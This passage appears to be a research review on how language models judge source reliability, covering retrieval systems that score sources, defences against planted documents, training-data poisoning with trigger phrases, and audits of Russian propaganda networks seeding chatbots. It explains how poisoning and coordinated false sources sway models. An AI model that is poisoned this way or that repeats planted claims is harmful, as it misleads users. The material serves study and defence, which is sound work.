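| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Much of this influence comes from the description of the method, and it is reasonable to give a documented analysis more weight than a bare opinion. The statistics add to that influence, and Pradhan and Goley estimate that impossible statistics added 74 percent as much as valid ones.

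They call this a failure to use an ability the models have, since each model could find such flaws when it reviewed the analyst's message on its own. But a model can't discount an error it doesn't notice, and the models reliably noticed only some of the flaws. All six identified the narrow interval in at least 95 percent of reviews, but even the best caught the impossible figure in the advertising scenario only 23 percent of the time.

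The models also used the numbers differently across scenarios. On customer retention, Opus 4.5 gave the analyst 60 percent of the total influence with no statistics, 72 percent with valid ones and 60 percent with impossible ones. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern. These models didn't give the analyst more influence for an impossible interval, but they didn't give the analyst less either, as a human reviewer probably would. The disease scenario is better evidence for the paper's claim. Opus 4.5 recognised an implausibly high correlation in 96 percent of isolated reviews, yet in the chat it raised the analyst's share from 74 to 84 percent.

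Instructions to check the statistics had mixed results. Pradhan and Goley conclude that these instructions make models sceptical in general. That fits Sonnet 4.5, whose index fell about as much for valid statistics as for impossible ones. Opus 4.5 was more selective, and its index fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and 0.05 for valid ones.

Presentation seems to matter most when no other source agrees with the analyst. When the researchers scrambled Qwen 32B's internal representation of the analyst's description, the model's estimate changed a lot if the analyst was alone and hardly at all if most of the others agreed. The style of a single false source written up as a technical analysis would therefore have the most influence when no other source backs it up. The index is a poor guide to this effect because its scale changes when other sources agree with the analyst. If the bank says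 82 percent instead of 48, the average of the others rises to about 57 and the gap to the analyst's 75 shrinks from 29 points to 18, so the same shift in the estimate produces a larger index.

### Judging reliability and acting on it

A model that gives weight to the wrong source may have misjudged the source, or it may have judged it correctly and then ignored that judgement. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues separated these two failures in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, such as the ratio of pupils to teachers in Angola in 1984. They then told the model that a news outlet had given another figure, which ranged from a third of the true value to three times it, and asked again. The 132 outlets were real, with reliability scores that combined several professional ratings.

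Over nearly 670,000 trials, the size of a model's revision had almost no relation to the outlet's reliability. The rank correlation was 0.03 for reliability and 0.07 for popularity, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is none. Even when the question was the same and the figures were equally wrong, the models made the larger revision for the more reliable outlet only 51 or 52 percent of the time.

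To find the cause, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each outlet before revising. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the professional scores, so the models had a fair idea of which outlets were reliable. Their revisions had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.09 with the professional scores. The models therefore judge reliability imperfectly and only partly act on their judgments. Asking for a rating first is an easy partial remedy.

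The experiment's design may make the result look worse than it is. The researchers paired figures with outlets at random, so reliable outlets were no more likely to be right than unreliable ones, and a model lost no accuracy by ignoring the outlets. But the models had no information about the random pairing, and ignoring outlets would make them less accurate outside the experiment.

Asking a model to rate sources is a poor test of how it will use them. Schuster and colleagues asked their models which of two sources was more credible, and compared the replies with the answers the models had chosen when given conflicting tables. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the replies favoured the same source as the answers, but more strongly. In 38, they favoured the other source. In one of Ahdritz and Kleiman's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted in its reasoning that fan fiction isn't a factual source, then included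 in its summary a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

### Does a good record carry over?

Unlike these tests, *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) gave the models each source's record. Six models read a log in which two invented villagers forecast each week, for 20 weeks, whether a river would rise or fall. One had been right 18 times and the other 10. One of the villagers then made a new claim, and the model rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. The table shows how much higher the rating was when the better forecaster made the claim.

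| Model | New river forecast | Natural cause | Spiritual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for the first column. If both outcomes are equally likely, the two ratings should be 90 and 50, a difference of 40 points. Sonnet and Qwen came close to this difference, but the other four models gave the record too little weight.

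The claims about natural causes explained local events, for instance that goat pens had caused a summer fever. There is no correct weight to give a source's record of predicting river levels when judging these claims, but that record is weak evidence of knowing what causes fevers. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave it as much weight on these claims as on claims about the river. ACCU also assumes that a source is equally accurate on every subject.

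The models gave the better forecaster almost no extra credit on spiritual explanations, such as that spirits of the burial ground had caused the fever. This may be partly because they gave those explanations a probability near zero to begin with, so Guan repeated the test with the models playing a villager in a world where spirits exist. Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5 still gave the better forecaster an advantage of 25 to 27 points on natural causes and only 5 to 9 on spiritual ones. The gap between the two kinds of explanation disappeared for Qwen.

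How the forecasters explained their success also affected the models' judgments. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, the advantage on natural causes shrank in all six models, even though the log was the same. For Sonnet, it fell from 22.9 points to 7.9.

### How current is the evidence?

Most of these results come from models that were small or already old by December 2026. Schuster et al. and Xu et al. used only downloadable models, and Khan et al. used mainly small ones. The most capable models in the larger comparisons were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. None of the studies tested the strongest public models of late 2026.

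Stronger models have not clearly solved the problem. Reasoning models did much better when Britannica contradicted 4chan, where the difference in quality is obvious. But Ashkinaze and colleagues found no improvement in larger or newer models when the sources were news outlets, which differ less in quality, and GPT-5's revisions followed reliability no more closely than GPT-4o's. The repetition test didn't allow written reasoning, so it is unclear whether a model that reasons would detect that the same table appeared twice.

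*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) found that language models discounted hearsay only a little. It tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newest models with relevant results, along with others. Jhang gave each model an everyday inference, then a sentence that made it more or less likely, and recorded the change in probability. The sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The average change was 16 to 29 points across 15 combinations of model and settings, and attributing the sentence to "someone" reduced it by 2 to 9 points in 13 of them. The correct discount is unknown, because the data give only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability. The test also didn't compare good sources with bad ones.

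## How can a retrieval system compute and use source reliability?

A search system that fetches passages for a language model can record how often each website has been right, which the model has no record of when passages in its prompt conflict. The system has the address of every page and handles many questions. Each question involves only a few documents, so a language model can read them all and compare their answers. A mistaken weight for a website is also easier to correct than a mistake in pretraining, because the new weight takes effect at the next question.

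The record takes time to build, so websites that rarely appear in searches need a cautious starting estimate.

The simplest way to use a reliability score is in ranking. Search systems usually rank passages by their similarity to the question, and *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes multiplying that similarity by a reliability score for the source. A passage with a similarity of 0.9 from a source with a reliability of 0.6 scores 0.54, so it ranks below a passage with a similarity of 0.8 from a source with a reliability of 0.9, which scores 0.72. The system still needs a way to estimate reliability and to determine whether reliability can settle a given disagreement between sources.

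### Why documents disagree

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) collects 458 questions from datasets known to produce conflicting search results. Annotators read up to ten results per question and sorted the questions into five types.

| Type | Example | Suitable answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | State it plainly | 161 |
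| Complementary answers | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine them, since it depends on the city | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Does fasting help people with diabetes? | Describe each side neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Give the latest figure | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the wrong source | 5 |

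Only 67 of the 297 disagreements had a single right answer, and in 62 of those the system mainly needed to compare dates. For the other 230, a reliability vote would pick one legitimate answer, discard the rest, and lower the reliability scores of the sources that gave them. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", search results gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles were about different events in the company's history. ACCU would count at least two of those sites as wrong.

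Cattan and colleagues chose questions likely to cause conflicts, so their counts don't show how often each type of conflict normally occurs. Misinformation may be more common outside their sample, because Google had already pushed many bad sites out of the top ten results.

Language models often fail to recognise the type of conflict. The best of five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, named it correctly 65.3 percent of the time. With an ordinary prompt, models responded suitably to 59 to 68 percent of questions. Telling them the correct type raised this by 24 percentage points on average, and having them guess the type first raised it by 9. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with written reasoning, guessing first helped most with conflicting opinions, where the share of suitable answers rose from 36 to 73 percent. On questions with no conflict, the share fell from 78 to 75 percent.

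Detecting that a conflict exists seems easier. The method in *ConflictScore* reports a conflict if at least one document supports a claim and another contradicts it. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it was right on 93.5 percent of 2,293 test cases. The researchers inspected 50 of the errors and blamed 28 on wrong or outdated labels in the test data.

Models don't necessarily write more careful answers when asked to. On 100 questions with conflicting evidence, 51.3 percent of the claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's answers were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Prompts that asked for balance reduced this share only to 50.2 percent. The paper also reports that giving a model feedback about such conflicts made its answers to TruthfulQA questions more truthful.

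### Cross-checking sources over many questions

For conflicts that do have one right answer, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* presents a system called RA-RAG, which applies truth discovery to retrieval:

1. For each of a few hundred questions, the system searches every source separately. A language model answers from that source's passages alone, or says "I don't know".
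2. A second model checks each answer against the passages and changes it to "I don't know" if they don't support it. Another groups answers that mean the same thing.
3. Starting from equal weights, the system alternates between voting on the answers and scoring the sources, as other truth discovery methods do. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that won the vote.
4. When a user asks something, the system works down the list from the most reliable source until four sources have given an answer, then takes a weighted vote among them.

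With N sources, a source with reliability w gets a weight of Nw − 1. In one example, a system queries six sources for the date when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* returned. Three give no date, two give November 2018, and one gives the correct date, November 2017. The two that agree have estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, so their weights are 0.56 and 0.92, for a total of 1.48. The correct source has an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so the system chooses November 2017. A source with a perfect record gets a weight of N − 1 under this formula, which avoids the infinite weight it would get under ACCU.

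The check in step 2 does the same job as the first layer of Google's Knowledge-Based Trust, which separated what a page stated from what a program misread. When Llama 3 8B received irrelevant passages, it still gave the correct answer 26 percent of the time, presumably from memory, and made up an answer 23 percent of the time. Without the check, the system would credit or blame the source for these answers. The check reduced both rates to below 5 percent.

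With 1,000 sources, stopping at four answers reduced language model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, and accuracy fell only from 78.0 to 76.8 percent.

The main test used nine simulated sources, each with documents on 60 percent of the questions. Honest sources were right 90 percent of the time and adversarial ones 10 percent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the number of adversarial sources. RobustRAG, an earlier defence, gets an answer from each passage separately and combines the keywords from these answers without scoring the sources.

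| Method | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 61.2 | 50.3 | 40.9 | 29.4 |
| RobustRAG | 67.6 | 54.0 | 36.8 | 20.1 |
| Majority vote | 74.0 | 68.6 | 55.7 | 32.7 |
| RA-RAG | 73.7 | 71.7 | 67.2 | 55.8 |
| Weighted vote with true reliabilities | 74.5 | 71.9 | 67.0 | 55.8 |

RA-RAG did about as well as a vote that used the sources' true reliabilities, even when seven of the nine sources were adversarial. Part of the decline in its performance was unavoidable, because the two honest sources would both lack documents on 16 percent of questions.

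The system could find the two honest sources only because the seven adversarial ones didn't cooperate. Each adversarial source picked one of nine false answers at random. If the language model reads every passage correctly, the true answer gets 1.5 votes per question on average and each false answer gets about 0.4. If the seven had always picked the same false answer, it would have received almost four votes and won the first round on most questions. The system would then have ranked the honest sources last, as ACCU did when three of the five bridge websites agreed on false years.

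The test with Google News was smaller and used real claims by two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news.

| Source | Claims | Share actually true | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.165 | 0.175 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.606 | 0.539 |
| News account | 244 | 0.738 | 0.660 |

These estimates are good enough to rank the three. But the politicians' claims came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, so the search may have returned published fact-checks, and the system may have partly repeated their verdicts. The researchers expect the method to have trouble with specialised subjects, which have few other sources to compare.

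### Passing trust from one document to another

RA-RAG needs sources that answer many of the same questions. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, instead score single documents, using ratings of a few documents as anchors. Their system, TrustPropRAG, links two documents if they come from the same source, or if a language model trained to compare texts finds that they support or contradict each other. Each document gets a trust score between 0 and 1, and the system looks for the scores that minimise a total penalty:

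- for a supporting or same-source pair with scores s and t, the penalty is (s − t)², which pulls the scores together
- for a contradicting pair, it is (s + t − 1)², which is zero if one score is 1 and the other 0
- for a rated document, it is the squared distance between its score and its rating

The system also multiplies each pair's penalty by its confidence in the link.

Suppose document A contradicts B, and B supports C. Without ratings, the mirror-image problem arises again, because the penalty is zero whether A scores 1 and the others 0, or A scores 0 and the others 1. If a user marks A as reliable, with a rating of 1, only the first solution has no penalty, so one rating determines all three scores. A wrong rating also affects all three. If someone wrongly marks C as reliable too, the scores with the lowest penalty become 0.75 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.75 for C, which no longer distinguish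 A from C.

The system then ranks passages by 0.6 times their trust scores plus 0.4 times their similarity to the question, and gives the language model the passages with their trust scores.

Li and Chen tested this on 300 questions from each of three datasets. For half the questions, they added documents that a language model had written to support a wrong answer. Simulated users rated 30 percent of all documents correctly. TrustPropRAG's accuracy was 3 to 11 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. The share of true documents among the five it retrieved rose from 38–57 percent to 77–96 percent.

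Part of this gain comes from how Li and Chen simulated the sources. Two of the datasets don't record where documents came from, so they assigned true and false documents to separate sets of invented sources. Every link between documents from the same source therefore joined two true documents or two false ones, which may not hold for real websites. A further test on those two datasets measures how much this helped.

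| Version | Correct answers (%) | True documents in the top five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 31 | 51 |
| Ratings without links | 36 | 62 |
| Ratings with support and contradiction links | 44 | 79 |
| Ratings with all links | 49 | 92 |

The third row gives the fairest estimate of what the links add, an 8-point improvement over using the ratings alone. The comparison with other systems is less fair because they received no ratings. Rating 30 percent of a real collection would be far too expensive, but most of the benefit appeared with ratings for only 10 percent. The system still beat the version without ratings when 40 percent of the ratings were wrong.

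### Rating one fact at a time

Some questions need several facts in sequence, so one false statement can make the answer wrong. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) breaks documents into triples, as Google's Knowledge Vault did, and has a language model rate each triple's credibility from 0 to 10. It combines this rating with the triple's relevance to the question. It then builds an answer one fact at a time, keeping several possible chains of facts and dropping the less probable ones.

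The credibility ratings limit how well ReliableRAG works. On one dataset, with one planted document per question, Llama 3 8B answered 19.3 percent of questions correctly with ordinary retrieval. ReliableRAG raised this to 53.4 percent in an idealised setting, but only to 40.3 percent when a language model supplied the ratings. Removing documents with low ratings achieved 38.6 percent, but ReliableRAG outperformed this method by 4 to 7 points on two other datasets.

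The rating model can reject a triple such as "Albert Einstein was the first recipient in 1921 of the Nobel Prize in Physics" only because it has learned the history of the prize. It can't use this kind of knowledge to check claims about recent events or a company's private figures, which are the main reasons to use retrieval. A source's past accuracy could help in those cases, but ReliableRAG doesn't use it.

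### Explaining a conflict or declining to answer

The system can report that the evidence doesn't favour one answer. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) measures how much the retrieved passages conflict and uses the result to choose between answering directly, explaining the disagreement and declining to answer.

A small language model first gives each passage points of evidence for each candidate answer. Suppose there are two candidates and a passage gets 8 points for one and none for the other. The belief assigned to the first answer is 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is uncommitted. An irrelevant passage gets no points, so all of the belief is uncommitted.

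If a second passage gives the other answer a belief of 0.8, the conflict between them is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The uncommitted part is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and each answer keeps 0.16. Dempster's rule, the classic way to combine such beliefs, discards the conflict and rescales the rest. That leaves each answer at 0.44 and only 0.11 uncommitted, so the result would seem fairly certain even though the system had no reason to prefer either answer.

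EvidentialRAG instead adds 60 percent of the conflict to the uncommitted part, which becomes 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.42. The system answers directly when this value is below 0.35, declines to answer when it is 0.65 or higher, and explains the disagreement in between, as it would here.

Hossain and colleagues tested this on questions with unreliable or contradictory passages. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a statement the evidence didn't support.

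| Method | Hallucination (%) | Conflict explained properly (%) | Declined to answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 68.4 | 12.1 | 5.2 |
| Corrective RAG | 45.3 | 35.2 | 25.1 |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8 | 51.2 | 39.2 |

Corrective RAG, the strongest alternative, checks whether the retrieved passages are good enough and takes corrective action if they aren't. EvidentialRAG declined to answer more often, which accounts for some of the drop in hallucination, but it also scored higher on a measure of factual accuracy. The two performed about equally on ordinary questions. Replacing EvidentialRAG's new rule with Dempster's raised hallucination to 45.6 percent, so the way the system handles conflict affects how often it hallucinates.

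The method combines passages one after another, and the order changes the outcome, a flaw that these results don't reveal. If two passages support one answer and a third supports the other, each with a belief of 0.8, the uncommitted part is 0.47 when the dissenting passage comes last and 0.22 when it comes second. The system would explain the disagreement in one case and answer directly in the other. The method also treats all passages as equally reliable, though Hossain and colleagues suggest adding source credibility. One way would be to multiply a passage's evidence points by its source's reliability.

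A developer can also train the language model itself to decline to answer. In *ERA*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) sort training questions by whether the model knows the answer and whether the retrieved passages contain it. If either is true, they train the model to prefer the right answer. If neither is true, they train it to prefer "I don't know" even to a correct answer, which could only be a lucky guess. They give extra weight to questions where strong evidence from the passages conflicts with the model's memory.

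Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.604 on a scale from 0 to 1 that balances good answers against justified refusals, compared with 0.524 for the best earlier training method. It declined 76 percent of the questions it should have declined, but about half of its refusals were on questions it could have answered. This training uses conflicts between the model's memory and the passages, so it doesn't teach the model which of two websites to believe.

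### Limiting what planted documents can do

Defences against planted documents usually assume something about how many there are. They depend on how many are among the few passages the system reads, not how many are in the whole collection. If five passages each get one vote, two planted ones can't outvote three honest ones that agree. But if one of the honest passages doesn't answer the question, the vote is tied two to two.

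RobustRAG assumes that most retrieved documents are trustworthy. In the test with nine sources, it did worse than ordinary retrieval once five were adversarial, when only about 46 percent of the relevant documents were true. ReliabilityRAG, another defence that Li and Chen describe, selects a set of passages that don't contradict one another. If it always takes the largest such set, it will choose three planted passages that agree over two genuine ones.

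TrustRAG groups similar passages and removes groups that look suspicious. Detection depends more on how similar the planted passages are than on how many there are, so a single planted passage worded differently would be hard to catch. In Li and Chen's tests, ReliabilityRAG and the first stage of TrustRAG both gave more correct answers than ordinary retrieval on all three datasets.

TrustPropRAG doesn't need an honest majority if its ratings reach the right documents. Li and Chen's mathematical analysis assumes that every connected group of documents contains at least one that users have rated. The system gives documents with many supporting links a high starting score, so a set of planted pages that support one another would keep that score if none of them were linked to a rated document.

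RA-RAG counts sources instead of documents, so a website with a hundred planted pages still gets one vote. An attacker would need to control many websites, or one that already has a good record.

### Invented conflicts and sources without a past

Most of these tests use falsehoods that a language model wrote on request. Natural examples are hard to collect, as Cattan and colleagues' five cases of misinformation show. The tests can't show whether generated falsehoods are easier or harder to detect than real ones.

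The simulated sources are also simpler than real ones. In RA-RAG's main test, a source has the same chance of being right on every question and never copies another source, which is rarely true of real websites.

Another weakness of tests on public facts is that a model can answer from what it learned in training, without weighing the documents. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 568 invented facts about companies. For each question, the model receives documents that are correct, outdated, false or irrelevant. The paper's method favours documents that seem to contain an answer and that let the model predict the next word confidently. It did best in 28 of 30 comparisons across these questions and standard datasets.

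But an outdated report also contains an answer, and a model can predict its words just as confidently. The test withholds each document's recorded date, the most useful clue for spotting outdated reports, unless the text mentions it. The false documents contain phrases such as "last I heard", so a model might do well by avoiding hesitant writing, which wouldn't help against a confident liar.

None of the tests includes a source whose reliability changes. RA-RAG calculates its weights in advance, so if somebody hacks an account with a good record, the false posts get the account's high weight until the next update.

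## How well do coordinated false sources work against AI systems?

Outside such experiments, governments and their contractors plant false stories on the web, partly hoping that AI systems will repeat them. Planting text to make a model produce a desired output is called data poisoning. A model may learn the planted text in training, or a search may return it when a user asks a question. Text learned in training is much harder to remove afterwards.

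### Planted text in training data

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that outsiders could cheaply poison training collections gathered from across the web, for instance by buying expired domains that a collection still listed or by editing Wikipedia just before somebody copied it. In 2025, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 planted documents were enough to poison them at every size, even though the larger models learned from far more ordinary text.

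Those documents taught the models to write gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. Nothing in ordinary text conflicted with that behavior, whereas honest pages contradict a lie about a well-known fact. Suppose 10,000 pages give a bridge's true opening year and 250 planted pages give a false one. A model that reproduces these frequencies will give the false year a probability of 2.4 percent. If only ten pages give the true year, that probability rises to 96 percent. The finding is therefore much more worrying for obscure facts than for famous ones.

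*Pravda in the pipeline*, published by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab in April 2026, reports a search for real propaganda in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. In November 2024, the archive held 37 articles from the English-language site of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. A year later, it held about 40,000. Each monthly release covers roughly two billion pages, so even if one release contained all 40,000 articles, they would be about one in 50,000 pages.

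A page in Common Crawl's archive doesn't necessarily end up in a model, because developers filter the text first. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, the opening sentence of known articles and checked whether it continued them. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced nothing from a site in another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. A Chinese network called Glassbridge mostly failed by accident, because its pages load their text with JavaScript, which the archive's crawler doesn't run, so the archive stored the pages without their text.

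DFRLab couldn't test Pravda's own articles this way because the model's training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of them. DFRLab's tests support the claim that some state-sponsored text has passed through a developer's filters, but not its broader conclusion that training data "has already been compromised". A model that can recite an article from its first sentence may still answer a question about the subject correctly.

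The best evidence that coordinated text changes a model's answers concerns China's official media rather than a covert network. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. After training on 6,400 articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. If the training had no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. For example, the original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, while the model trained on scripted news answered no. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates had a weaker effect.

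This experiment measured favourable opinions, not belief in false facts. It also used a model trained on little Chinese text, so there was less other text to offset the articles than there would be in a commercial model. But state-coordinated text of this kind is far more common than Pravda's. Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese text in an open training collection, to state-coordinated articles. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent.

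Commercial models show a pattern consistent with this. Waight and colleagues report that nine annotators compared Chinese and English answers to the same political questions, and found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3 percent of comparisons. Chinese text that the state hasn't influenced may also be more favourable to China than English text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of state media. The researchers think the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional, without anyone needing to target AI.

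### The Pravda network

The Pravda network appears to target AI. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes about 150 websites aimed at 49 countries. They first appeared in April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced them to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites only republish content from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and they produced about 3.6 million articles in 2024.

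Hardly anybody reads the network's sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, argued in February 2025 that the network was probably meant to influence AI models rather than human readers, and called the tactic LLM grooming. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* quotes leaked documents that describe a similar Russian aim, to "create an alternative information ecosystem" and shape what AI systems will later "know".

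Chatbots also send some readers to these sites. According to Espreso, a Ukrainian news outlet, almost 10 percent of referrals to News Pravda in one quarter came from Claude. The number of people was probably small, since ChatGPT and Claude each sent fewer than 5,000 visitors to Sputnik's much better-known English site, where together they supplied about 6 percent of referrals. Far more people may read a chatbot's answer without following its links, so the content of the answer matters more than the links.

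### What the chatbot audits found

The most widely quoted figure comes from NewsGuard, whose analysts asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread and judged that 33 percent of the answers repeated them. About six weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran a similar test and got 5 percent.

In 2026, the British think tank Demos tested a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner paramilitary group, founded it in 2021, and both the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. The study covered 3,000 answers, according to its co-author Miller (2026) in *AI Manipulation*.

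*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) covers topics that mainstream outlets had barely reported. In the largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), Greene and Shapiro generated the questions automatically from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

| Audit | Sample | Questions | What counted as failure | Failures (%) |
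|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 chatbots, 450 answers | 15 false claims, each asked neutrally, as if true, and with intent to mislead | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 33 |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 4 chatbots, 416 answers | 13 prompts, 10 of them on obscure claims | Supporting the claim | 5 |
| Miller, for Demos, July 2026 | 5 models, 3,000 answers | 50 lurid stories from one sanctioned group | Endorsing the story or treating it as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6 |
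| GDI, October 2026 | 2 models, 128 answers each | Contested or false claims with little mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, flagged or not | 70 and 71 |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 5 models, nearly 90,000 answers | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10 |

The failure rates in the table run from 5 to 71 percent.

### Why the results disagree

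Much of the disagreement comes from what each audit counts as a failure. For example, we can score the same answers in three ways using GDI's figures. The table gives the percentage of all answers that would fail under each rule.

| Rule | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| The answer repeats the claim | 70 | 71 |
| It also neither flags nor contradicts the claim | 28 | 57 |
| It presents the claim as true | 20 | 34 |

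The two models score equally badly under the first rule, but Mistral does about twice as badly as the other model under the second. The first rule is a poor measure of harm because a model usually has to mention a claim to debunk it. Still, 20 percent is a high rate for presenting contested claims as true.

The scoring in the Demos study matters just as much. The study counted 16.6 percent of answers as failures. Another 30.9 percent discussed the topic without telling the user that the source was under sanctions, and counting those as failures would raise the total to 47.5 percent. The Estonian Language Institute's benchmark instead ranks models by whether they avoid taking positions on topics that Russia uses in its strategic narratives, according to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026).

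A chatbot can also cite a source without endorsing its claims. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a US think tank, measures propaganda by the sources that models cite, but in the test by Alyukov and colleagues, only four of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site used it to support a false claim. Microsoft's Copilot gave nearly all of the 34. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, so the chatbot that cited Pravda most was not the one that most often endorsed its stories.

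The two 2025 audits found fairly similar citation rates. In NewsGuard's test, 56 of 450 answers, or 12 percent, linked to false Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues reused five of NewsGuard's prompts, and 14 of the 160 answers, or 9 percent, cited Pravda. They criticise NewsGuard for treating answers that repeated a claim the same as answers that flagged it as disinformation. Under its published rules, NewsGuard counted outright refutations separately, but it classed an answer as a failure if it repeated a claim and only urged caution.

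NewsGuard divided its prompts equally among neutral questions, leading questions that assumed the false claim was true, and malicious requests for misinformation, some of which included instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. Its report doesn't give separate results for each type. If chatbots failed on 10 percent of neutral prompts, 30 percent of leading ones and 60 percent of malicious ones, the average would be 33 percent, but a person asking in good faith would see a false claim only 10 percent of the time. *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile post on the blog flyingpenguin, makes a similar objection to Demos, whose researchers wrote all their own questions.

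Greene and Shapiro attribute the high rates in earlier work mainly to a lack of scale. But a small sample makes a result less precise; it doesn't bias it. Even if NewsGuard's 450 answers about 15 claims were only as informative as 15 independent answers, chance would typically move the result by about 12 points. The gap between NewsGuard's 33 percent and Greene and Shapiro's figure is at least 23 points. NewsGuard's choice of questions and its scoring seem more likely explanations, and the chatbots may also have improved since March 2025.

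Small samples are a more serious problem for the low estimate of 5 percent. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated a prompt, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot and Grok-2 changed their verdict on the claim only 3 to 4 percent of the time, so the study's 416 answers contain little more information than asking four chatbots 13 questions once each. Greene and Shapiro's 6,000 questions give a much better estimate for questions about Ukraine in general, where they found the lowest rates. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's perspective also questioned it.

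No model was best on every measure. Greene and Shapiro found that Gemini cited no Kremlin sites, Claude nearly always corrected the Kremlin's perspective, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it. An audit's ranking of the models would therefore depend on which of these it measured.

Some of the audits also tested models in a form that few people use. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the Demos study used GPT-4.1 Mini, a model that only developers could access and that OpenAI had since retired. Mistral similarly distinguished the raw models in the study from its finished product. Alyukov and colleagues avoided this problem by typing their prompts into the chatbots' public websites.

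### When no honest source covers the topic

Differences in how much other coverage each claim had partly account for the gap between the high and low results. Alyukov and colleagues call a topic a data void when few reliable documents cover it, so unreliable ones dominate the search results. Ten of their 13 prompts concerned narrow claims, such as stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia that appeared only on Pravda sites. All 34 answers that cited Pravda came from those ten prompts. None of the 96 answers to the other three prompts, which concerned widely debunked claims, cited it. GDI asked only about data voids, which helps explain why its rate is so much higher.

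Truth discovery has the same weakness. When only one website makes a claim, the probability ACCU gives that claim is its starting assumption about the site's accuracy, such as 0.8. If a second website repeats the claim, the probability rises to 0.994 (with ten possible false values). Without an independent honest source, the algorithm has no evidence against a false claim, and each coordinated copy raises the claim's probability.

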